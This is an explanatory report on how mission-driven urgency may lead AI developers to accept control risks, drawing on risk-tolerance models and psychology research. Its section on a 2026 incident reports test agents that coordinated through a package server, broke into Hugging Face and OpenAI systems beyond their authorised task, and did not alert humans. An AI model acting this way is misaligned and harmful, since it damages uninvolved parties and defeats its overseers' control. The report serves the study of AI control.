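# When mission-driven urgency leads well-meaning developers to accept AI control risks

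## What it means for a developer to accept a control risk

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, and the people who work in them. Many of them hope that these models will cure diseases, speed up science or help with climate change. Some of the same people think that humans could lose control of the models, but continue to build them. One reason they give is mission-driven urgency, the belief that a cause is so important and pressing that delay is itself a serious harm. Psychology and the history of other risky technologies matter as much as computer science in working out whether that belief distorts their judgment of the danger, and who could stop them if it does.

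Control risk here means the chance that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot reliably detect, stop or reverse. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents two differing official definitions of "loss of control". The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) looked for a definition that policymakers could apply without changing it, first in AI and then in defence, aviation and nuclear power, and found none. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, if there is enough disruption. The definition used here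 is broad enough to include a system that escapes its limits for a week before engineers shut it down.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The company runs such tests to learn what a model can do and what safeguards it needs before release. In the benchmark, ExploitGym, an AI agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. The instructions prohibited any other method. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, with no internet access and a connection only to an internal server that supplied software packages. It omitted some of the safeguards used in its public products.

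Many of the tasks probably had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents stuck on such tasks discovered that they could leave one another notes on the package server. OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from the independent evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. It also reports that about 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got in using previously unknown software flaws and login credentials they had found exposed online.

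The agents were trying to pass the test, and most already had the flag through a shortcut. They had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that an automated grader would check how they got it, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that grader worked. Hugging Face's engineers, in a timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions. METR's reading deserves more weight because METR had the agents' written reasoning, while Hugging Face worked mostly from logs. But the two motives overlapped. Of 100 agents that joined at the peak hour, METR's classifier found an interest in the grader in 97 and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents got the flag, and the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

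Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged the same limit, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to join. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

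The damage was small for an intrusion of that size. Hugging Face's first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported on 16 July that the agents had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with no sign of tampering with public models. The company's later timeline identified the customer content as five datasets, all apparently connected with the benchmark. The agents also attacked OpenAI itself and had administrator access to one of its research clusters by 19 July. A wider review followed, and by late September OpenAI had notified dozens of outside parties about unwanted activity by its models, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). The Hugging Face attack was still the worst case OpenAI had identified.

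By the definition used here, detection failed first. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen one agent using a message board and others reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how much that mattered. Hugging Face did stop the agents, but only on 13 July, and OpenAI's own alert came six days after that. The damage could be only partly reversed, because engineers can rebuild servers and replace credentials but cannot take back copied data. Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, the episode would not count as a loss of control.

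METR's investigators describe the limits of their account at length. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, depended on OpenAI for their data, and gave it the right to redact non-public information. The transcripts were so long that the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to read much of them, and they could not rule out that it misled them. They did not examine how training produced the behaviour. Neither METR nor OpenAI attributes the lapses to a sense of mission, so the incident illustrates a control risk but is not evidence of why developers accept one.

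### Estimating a risk and accepting it

The seriousness of the incident is debatable. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, grants in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it injured no one and cost little. But he argues that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage, and worries that one could take over the internet within six to twelve months. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", but its follow-up tests are more reassuring about products already on sale. The model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT in public use. OpenAI's monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but they had not been running on the tests involved.

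A person's risk estimate is how likely and how bad they think a harm is, and their acceptance threshold is the largest risk they are willing to take for a given benefit. Better evidence can correct the estimate, but no experiment can settle how much danger a cure is worth. An outsider who sees only that a developer went ahead cannot tell whether the developer put the chance of disaster at one in a million or put it at one in ten and accepted it.

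The simplest rule is to proceed if the benefit, B, is greater than p × L, where p is the probability of the loss and L is its size, measured in the same unit as B, such as lives. Cautious people usually want a margin above break-even, because p is a guess and some losses are permanent. They can multiply the expected loss by a safety factor, k, and proceed only if B is greater than k × p × L. The acceptance threshold is then an expected loss of B / k.

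Suppose a developer believes that a new model would save 1 million lives but has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a disaster that would kill 100 million people. The expected loss is 500,000 lives, so the project is acceptable if the benefit only has to exceed the expected loss. A developer who requires the benefit to be more than ten times the expected loss would stop, because the model would have to save more than 5 million lives. Urgency can overturn the decision to stop in four ways.

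| What urgency changes | B | p × L | k | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 million | 500,000 | 10 | Stop |
| The benefit looks larger | 6 million | 500,000 | 10 | Proceed |
| The probability looks smaller (0.05 per cent) | 1 million | 50,000 | 10 | Proceed |
| The same risk seems tolerable | 1 million | 500,000 | 1 | Proceed |
| Nobody does the check | unknown | unknown | none | Proceed |

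A larger B may be justified. If people die while they wait for a treatment, the harm of waiting belongs in the calculation. But B has to be the gain from going ahead now compared with going ahead later and more safely, and it is easy to include everything AI might ever achieve by mistake. A smaller p is justified if evidence is the reason for lowering it. Shrinking the margin is a change in values, which a developer can defend openly, but it is also the easiest change to make without noticing. Skipping the check leaves colleagues and regulators with no number to dispute. The unmonitored tests at OpenAI illustrate what can go wrong when a check is missing, whatever the reason.

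### How much risk other industries tolerate

Older industries have written down their acceptance thresholds. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death as intolerable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. For a single accident that kills 50 or more people, the limit is 1 in 5,000 a year. US nuclear regulators use a benchmark for severe core damage of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. American and European rules require any failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which engineers read as about one in a billion per flight hour.

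AI has no agreed line of this kind, but there are risk estimates that could be compared with one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts assessed 24 types of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and revise their answers. A "catastrophic" outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses within five years. If companies and governments continued as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. With practical safeguards in place, five risks stayed above 10 per cent and all 24 stayed above 5 per cent. Among the published top-five figures, the highest that bears directly on control was 21.5 per cent (95 per cent interval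 16.9 to 26.4), for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, cyber-offence and copying themselves.

Spread evenly over five years, 21.5 per cent is a little under 5 per cent a year, more than 200 times the British line for an accident with 50 deaths. The comparison is rough because the British line applies to one industrial site, while the experts were judging AI across the whole world. Their category also includes deliberate misuse by humans and purely financial disasters. Saeri and colleagues stress that the figures summarise beliefs and that 10 per cent is only a reference level. People who agree to answer three rounds of questions about AI risk may also worry about it more than their colleagues do. Even so, a hundredth of the estimate would be intolerable under the British line.

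The British limit is ten times stricter for the public than for workers, because workers take on the danger as part of a job and the public has it imposed on them. Almost everyone exposed to a control risk also has it imposed on them. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and neither did the cloud customer whose rented machine the agents used as a base. In the Delphi study, the experts rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI, governments and standards bodies as the most responsible. Saeri and colleagues call this mismatch a form of moral hazard.

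The rule B > p × L hides the problem because it adds up everyone's gains and losses as if they belonged to one person. A developer could reply that strangers could also gain from the cures, and that inventors do not normally ask the public for permission. That is a fair answer for most inventions, since courts and regulators can deal with the damage afterwards. It is weaker when nobody may be able to stop or reverse the harm.

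### What "well-meaning" covers

In this report, a developer is well-meaning if they sincerely believe the system will benefit other people, and would build it differently or not at all without that belief. They may be wrong, and they may have other motives too.

Amodei describes the motive in personal terms. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself had an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. In the same essay, he calls building too fast "reckless" and describes Anthropic's aim as showing that a company can "build carefully and succeed commercially". That combination makes motives hard to sort out from outside, because mission, money, status and curiosity about a hard problem are usually all reasons to build.

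A developer's conduct reveals its motive only when different motives would lead it to act differently, and clear cases are hard to find. After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its training at what it calls significant cost, but a company devoted to humanity and one worried about lawsuits and regulators would both do that. Amodei wants the industry to slow down, but he also argues that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice "commercial advantage". Asking the developers would not settle the question either, since people are unreliable at reporting their own reasons.

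Sceptics conclude that the mission is mostly cover for self-interest. They argue that promising cures attracts staff and investors, and that warning of catastrophe makes the product sound powerful and invites rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have drawn accusations of hype and regulatory capture. The sceptics' account has the advantage of simplicity, since the profit motive alone can explain why companies with quite different founding ideals have all ended up racing to build bigger models. It explains less well why some staff warn the public about their own employer's work, sometimes to their own detriment.

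The two positions in this dispute may also be less opposed than they seem. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence so that it favours a conclusion one already wants, and a person with shares, a reputation and ten years' work in a project has strong reasons to want to believe it is safe enough. Such a person can be entirely honest about the mission and still have a badly skewed estimate of p.

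## The argument that delay costs lives

A developer can estimate the danger correctly and still decide to go ahead, because waiting does harm too. People die every day of diseases that a better model might help cure, and a company that delays the model for safety may also delay the cure. This reason for accepting a control risk is unusually easy to check, since much of it is arithmetic.

### The premises

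Amodei's concern about delay is personal, since slightly faster research might have saved his father. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that he started out as a biologist and joined the AI field in 2014, once he thought AI would eventually be the best way to speed up medical research.

Stated in full, the argument has five premises:

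1. Huge numbers of people are dying of causes that better medicine could prevent.
2. Very capable AI would prevent many of those deaths, years before human researchers could do so alone.
3. For every week that developers hold the AI back, the cures arrive a week later, and the people who die in that week miss them.
4. A death that results from waiting matters as much as a death that results from going ahead.
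5. The extra safety gained by waiting would save fewer lives than the wait costs.

A developer who puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent can accept all five points in the list, because none of them requires thinking that AI is safe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people already die every day, so not building AI is dangerous too. He thinks building it is more like risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die within months than like Russian roulette, the comparison opponents make. The patient may sensibly wait for a better surgeon, but every week of waiting carries a risk.

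Amodei feels the urgency and still wants to slow down. He considers a complete stop undesirable, partly because of AI's benefits, but he rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. If careful work can reduce the risk, some delay may be worthwhile, and the dispute is then about how much safety a given delay would add.

### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, he assumes people would live another 40 years on average. With it, he assumes medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives the longer expected life when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which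 is true for any x below about 97 per cent. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

Developers can also launch later, so Bostrom works out how long they should wait. In his model, people die at a yearly rate of m₀ (1 in 40) before the launch and m₁ (1 in 1,400) after it, while safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe at a continuous rate r. His formula for the best launch date implies that developers should launch once the chance of catastrophe has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r). The figures below come from that formula.

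| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its current level | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The best delay is longest when safety research moves at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if research is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast. Bostrom also considers people who care less about the distant future or dislike risking the years they already have. These changes lengthen the best delay, though seldom by much.

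Assuming that 1 in 40 people die each year overstates the harm of short delays. At that rate, about 205 million of the world's 8.2 billion people would die in the first year, but the actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million. Bostrom chose 1 in 40 to match the average remaining lifespan, which is sensible over decades but misleading over months. Using the actual death rate in the formula lowers the 19 per cent in the table to about 6 per cent.

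His more detailed models separate the time it takes to build a superhuman system from any pause before its full release. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly. The best plan is often to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also models repeated safety tests, in which developers launch the system if the results are good and wait longer if they are bad. The tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

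Bostrom is more guarded than the 97 per cent figure suggests. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers, and in the paper itself he says he is not recommending any particular policy. The message became blunter when Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, covered the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026). He put it under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", though a line below did mention that a pause might make sense at the very end.

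### Jones on wealth and longer lives

The economist Charles Jones asks how much risk would be worth taking for greater wealth, and then adds longer lives. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year, with a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity in each year of use. He made up the risk figure, because he wanted to see what the answer depends on. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

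δ × v ≤ g

where δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v is roughly 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need of extra money. With these numbers, people should stop using the AI when v reaches 10. If the danger were 2 per cent a year, they should never start, because 2 × 6 is already more than 10.

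How soon v reaches 10 depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. People would then use the AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, accepting a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. With a sharper curve (γ = 2 in Jones's notation), welfare has an upper limit, and people would stop after four and a half years, 57 per cent richer, having accepted a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

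In a second model, all the risk comes when people first switch the AI on. With γ = 2 and 10 per cent growth, Jones finds that a risk of up to 4.9 per cent is acceptable. Even infinite consumption would raise the limit only to about 7 per cent. But if AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived to 200 instead of 100, the limit for the 10 per cent growth case would rise to 29 per cent. This is because the ceiling on welfare limits the value of extra wealth but not of extra years of life. A developer who promises cures therefore has a much stronger case for taking a large risk than one who promises abundance.

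Jones notes that his model treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of people, although many people feel that extinction is worse. He also notes that it leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. A correction in August 2025 showed that a coding error had hidden some cases in which a pause was the best choice.

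### The climate version

At a summit in Washington in October 2024, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said that the world would miss its climate goals anyway. He added, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it." He was talking about AI's energy demand, not control risk, but the reasoning is similar: because the problem is urgent and AI may solve it, restraint is the greater danger.

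Published estimates give him some support. The International Energy Agency, in *Energy and AI* (2025), estimated that generating electricity for data centres emitted about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. It expected this to reach 300 million tonnes by 2035, or 500 million if demand grew especially fast. Widespread use of existing AI applications, for example to run factories and buildings more efficiently, could save about 1.4 billion tonnes a year by then. Nicholas Stern and colleagues, in *Green and intelligent* (2025), were more optimistic, estimating savings of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 from power, food and road transport, against an increase of 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes from AI's own energy use.

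The emissions in that comparison are more certain than the savings. Data centres emit carbon as soon as they draw power from fossil fuels, while the savings depend on grid operators, manufacturers and households changing what they do. The agency saw no momentum that would guarantee such changes. Its estimated savings of 1.4 billion tonnes also come from applications that already exist, so the estimate is a reason to use today's AI more widely but is little evidence about whether anyone should train a more dangerous model.

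### Driverless cars as an earlier case

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, of the American research organisation RAND, made a similar argument about driverless cars in their report *The Enemy of Good*. They compared releasing the cars when they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were nearly perfect. In the best-known pair of scenarios, from RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), the cars would save 1.1 million American lives by 2070 if consumers could buy them in 2020. If regulators held them back until 2040, the cars would save 580,000, and about half a million more people would die.

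Most of the difference comes from twenty more years of use. Kalra and Groves also assumed that the cars would learn from the miles they drove, so early release would make them safer sooner. Early release saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios they ran, which had different rates of adoption and improvement. Kalra still thought the right moment was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect", because one bad crash could turn the public against the whole industry. Kalra's husband ran a driverless-vehicle company at the time, and RAND states that neither he nor the company influenced the work.

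The forecast underestimated how safe driverless cars would be and greatly overestimated their adoption. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020, but consumers still cannot buy a car that drives itself everywhere. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American insurance industry institute IIHS, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same four cities. Over about 50 million driverless miles, the cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. Waymo's own figures show that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a difference of 55 crashes.

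Those 271 million miles are less than 0.01 per cent of the distance Americans drive in a year, going by the death rate in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). At that rate, there would have been about three deaths if humans had driven the same distance, too few to show how many lives Waymo has saved. The service is growing, with about 51,000 rides a day in California in September 2026, but nearly half of its miles there carry no passenger, according to Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

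Waymo's record partly supports RAND's argument. If cars this safe could replace most human drivers, many people are dying because the cars are spreading slowly. But the cars became much safer than human drivers while the fleet was still tiny, so they did not need mass release to improve. The comparison with AI is also limited. A bad crash kills a handful of people, and the company can then take its cars off the road and fix the fault, whereas developers may get no second attempt after a serious loss of control over AI.

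### A worked example

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose AI would avert 6 million deaths a year, about a tenth of all deaths. A six-week delay, the minimum length of the training delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026, would then cost about 0.7 million lives:

6 million × 6/52 ≈ 0.7 million

With 8.2 billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 82 million lives in expectation. The delay is therefore expected to save more lives than it loses if it lowers that chance by more than 0.7 million / 8.2 billion, or about 0.0084 percentage points. The table shows how this break-even point changes with the inputs.

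| Deaths averted a year | Length of delay | Lives lost by waiting | Break-even fall in extinction risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | Six weeks | 0.07 million | 0.0008 |
| 6 million | Six weeks | 0.7 million | 0.0084 |
| 62 million (every death) | Six weeks | 7.2 million | 0.087 |
| 6 million | One year | 6 million | 0.073 |
| 62 million (every death) | Ten years | 620 million | 7.6 |

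Even if an AI abolished death the day it came out, delaying its release by six weeks would do no more harm than raising the chance of extinction by 0.087 percentage points. Anyone who thinks six weeks of good safety work would lower that chance by 0.1 percentage points should therefore wait, however much they expect from the AI's cures.

The benefit of waiting has no such ceiling. Suppose the chance of extinction is 5 per cent and safety work reduces it by a tenth of its current level each year. Six weeks of work would then lower it by about 0.06 percentage points, seven times the break-even figure for 6 million deaths. If the chance were 0.5 per cent, the same work would lower it by only 0.006 points, and waiting would lose more lives than it saved. If the company did nothing useful with the time, waiting would lose lives without saving any. The decisive input is therefore how much the delay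 lowers the risk, which is also the one input nobody has measured.

A safety factor changes the answer too. A developer who multiplies the expected loss by ten, like the cautious one in the previous section, would wait even if doing so lowered the risk by only 0.0008 points. Counting every future cure, instead of only those a delay would postpone, has the opposite effect because it overstates the loss from waiting. In this example, ten years of cures would save 60 million people, but a six-week delay puts only 0.7 million of those lives at stake, so the larger figure overstates the loss by a factor of almost 90.

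The sum leaves out people not yet born, as Bostrom's does. Including them usually favours patience, since extinction would prevent every later generation from existing, while a delay would do each of them little harm. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be right on that view, if they made extinction less likely. In Jones's model, giving the future more weight pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can exceed 90 per cent, because every later generation also lives longer.

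### Which benefits a delay would postpone

The harm from delaying a new AI model depends on how many cures need it. Scientists can still use the current model and specialised tools, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, so only the cures that need the new model are delayed. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing could come from weaker or more specialised AI, and that it would greatly strengthen the case for patience. He calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, waiting 50 years for a safer launch would carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now.

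Defenders of speed can reply that the largest benefits will need the most capable systems. Curing most diseases would take a system that can plan and run research for months with little help, and that independence also makes it hard to control. The argument is plausible for ageing and the diseases scientists understand least, but weaker for illnesses that already have treatments, where patients go untreated because there is too little money or too few clinics.

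Cures would reach patients some time after a model launches, because someone has to test them, make them in quantity and get them to hospitals around the world. Bostrom makes this point about the systems that come just before superintelligence, which he doesn't expect to lower death rates quickly, yet in his main models mortality falls sharply as soon as superintelligence launches. Delay would still do harm if this lag were fixed, since a drug that needs five years of trials arrives six weeks late if its discovery slips by six weeks. But if trials are the bottleneck, a new drug may join a queue, and discovering it six weeks later may not delay its arrival. The lag also means that people too ill to live until the trials end bear the risk of an early launch without getting the cure.

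### Whether waiting makes AI safer

Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers can learn far more from them. He believes an extra year or two spent making models behave as intended could "greatly reduce" the chance that something goes seriously wrong.

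Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Work may move into secret or military programmes. Chips and algorithms may keep improving in the meantime, so that progress jumps when the pause ends, and rivals who never stopped may cancel the gain altogether. He does not estimate how likely each of these is. But Amodei's "greatly" is not a measurement either, and Bostrom assumes the rates of safety progress in his models.

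A delay is easier to judge when it has a definite purpose. If OpenAI had delayed its July tests until its monitors were running on them, the wait would have removed a known weakness and probably postponed no cures. The benefits of a year's halt across the whole industry are much harder to predict, so the argument against delay is stronger there.

### Who may accept the risk for others

A competent adult with a heart condition can refuse surgery even when it would improve their odds, whereas a frontier developer would in effect be operating on everyone, including those who would refuse. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests differ. The old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so he thinks that giving priority to the worst off would shorten the best delay. By the same reasoning, a young, healthy and rich developer should personally prefer to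 wait, unless the profit and glory of launching first outweigh the benefits of waiting.

Many of the people concerned would also dispute the odds. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is 58, so he is among the existing people whose lives Bostrom counts. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. A developer who acts on a private estimate of p imposes that estimate on people who have good reason to reject it. The developer's self-interest may not protect those people either. In Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), a risk of a few per cent can be a rational gamble for humanity, and selfish actors who care about their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

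The best reply is that waiting is also a decision made for other people. Nobody asked today's cancer patients whether they would accept a slower search for a cure, and no policy could win the agreement of all 8.2 billion people. That is a good objection to giving everyone a veto, but it does not show that the companies should decide. Amodei writes that society must have a say and that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate. But if that debate delayed the cures by six weeks, as many people would die as from a six-week delay for safety research.

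## How belief in a benefit lowers the risk people perceive

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people who think a technology is useful also tend to think it is safe. The arithmetic of delay requires separate estimates of a new model's benefit and its danger, but people often fail to keep the two separate. If developers do the same, hope for a cure could lower their estimate of p, the probability of disaster, without any new evidence about safety.

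### The affect heuristic

In reality, risk and benefit probably rise together. A very useful activity may be dangerous or safe, but a useless one is unlikely to be very dangerous, because society would ban it if it were. Yet people tend to rate more useful things as less risky. They tend to see vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as very useful and fairly safe, and cigarettes, alcohol and food additives as dangerous and not much use.

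In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people see less risk where they see more benefit because they judge both from one overall feeling, which psychologists call "affect". The feeling serves as a heuristic, or mental shortcut, because people can use it without comparing the facts about risk with the facts about benefit. For example, someone asked about the risk of nuclear power might picture the Chernobyl accident and feel bad. That feeling comes to mind faster than any accident statistics, so the person answers that the risk is high. Asked next about the benefits, the person relies on the same feeling and answers that they are low. Someone who pictures clean, cheap electricity gives the opposite answers.

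A less emotional explanation is that people may weigh the good against the bad and report the balance, whether they are asked about risk or benefit. Finucane and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether feeling was involved.

They expected people in a hurry to deliberate less and rely more on feeling. They asked 54 first-year psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to nuclear power plants, on seven-point scales. About half the students could take as long as they liked. The rest watched a clock run down and had 5.2 seconds for each item before the computer started beeping.

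The researchers calculated the correlation between the students' risk and benefit ratings for each item. A correlation of −1 would mean that higher benefit ratings always went with lower risk ratings, and 0 would mean no relation. The average was −0.12 without time pressure and −0.37 with it. For chemical plants it went from −0.10 to −0.62, and for nuclear power plants from −0.07 to −0.30.

The evidence is weaker when each student's risk and benefit ratings are compared across items. Their correlation averaged −0.33 without time pressure and −0.45 with it, a borderline statistically significant difference. The unhurried students were also fairly quick, taking about 5.5 seconds per item compared with 4.4 for the others. Developers who feel their mission is urgent still have months to study data and argue with colleagues, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether that kind of urgency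 distorts their estimates.

### Good news about benefits

The other experiment is closer to the developer's situation, because it tested whether information about benefits changes people's view of risk. At the University of Oregon, 213 students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. There were four kinds of text, describing high benefits, low benefits, high risks or low risks, and each student read only one kind. The high-benefit text on nuclear power described its almost unlimited supply and independence from foreign oil, but didn't mention its safety.

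The average ratings mostly moved as Finucane and colleagues had predicted. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not discuss benefits. Individual students were much less consistent. Each text was meant to raise or lower students' rating of either risk or benefit. It did so only half the time, and in 45 per cent of those cases the other rating also moved as predicted. Both ratings therefore moved as predicted in less than a quarter of trials.

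Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with the same texts and 1,552 people, half in the United States and half in Britain. They preregistered the study, recording their methods and analysis plan in advance. They did not repeat the time-pressure experiment. The table shows how much people changed their rating of whichever their text had left out, the risk or the benefit.

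| What the text described | Rating it left out | Predicted change | Average change (ten-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High benefit | Risk | Fall | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Rise | −0.14 |
| High risk | Benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Rise | +0.74 |

The top row matters most for the developers in question. People who read only about a technology's usefulness judged it somewhat safer, but those who read that it had little use did not judge it riskier. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of low benefits may stir too little feeling to change people's view of the risk, or that people know useless technologies are seldom very dangerous. The high-risk text had the largest effect, lowering perceived benefits by a full point. Enthusiasts may therefore underrate AI's dangers, and critics who dread it may underrate benefits such as cures.

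After the replication, the link between the two judgments is hard to dismiss as a fluke. But Efendic and colleagues did not test whether feeling causes the link, and they say that a less emotional explanation remains plausible. Some of the change in perceived risk may be sensible. The high-benefit text mentioned that nuclear power already supplied a substantial share of America's electricity, and a reader could infer that something so widely used must be reasonably safe. Nobody can make that inference about an AI system that does not exist yet.

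### One hope, two errors

A developer who judges by feeling can overestimate the benefit and underestimate the risk at the same time. Consider again the cautious developer with a tenfold safety margin, whose model would save 1 million lives but might kill 100 million people. Suppose enthusiasm makes the benefit look 2.5 times larger and the probability of those deaths look 2.5 times smaller.

| What enthusiasm changes | Benefit | Chance of disaster | Benefit required | Decision |
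|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 million | 0.5% | 5 million | Stop |
| Only the benefit | 2.5 million | 0.5% | 5 million | Stop |
| Only the probability | 1 million | 0.2% | 2 million | Stop |
| Both | 2.5 million | 0.2% | 2 million | Proceed |

It takes both errors to change the decision. The developer can truthfully say that they kept the tenfold safety margin throughout. The factor of 2.5 is invented for the example, because a change of 0.62 points on a rating scale cannot be converted into a probability.

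### Motivated reasoning

Developers spend more than five seconds on such questions, but slow thinking can defend a first impression as well as correct it. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed several decades of experiments and argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can find a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. Their search for that justification is biased, because they recall facts and rules that support the conclusion and don't notice that they would have recalled different ones if they had wanted a different conclusion.

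In one experiment Kunda describes, psychologists led some students to believe that introverts do better academically and others that extraverts do. Those told that introverts do better were quicker to remember times when they had been introverted. In a related study, extraverts told the same thing rated themselves as somewhat less extraverted than they otherwise would have, but still as much more extraverted than the introverts did.

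Those limits are weaker when the evidence is vague. People are more likely to rate themselves above average on a trait such as sensitivity, which each person can define in a flattering way, than on a trait with a clear meaning. The tendency shrinks when researchers supply the definition. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, conclude from later research that the bias is especially common where information is open to interpretation. They also note that reality limits it, since there is little point in believing that one is a gifted athlete if the next race will prove otherwise.

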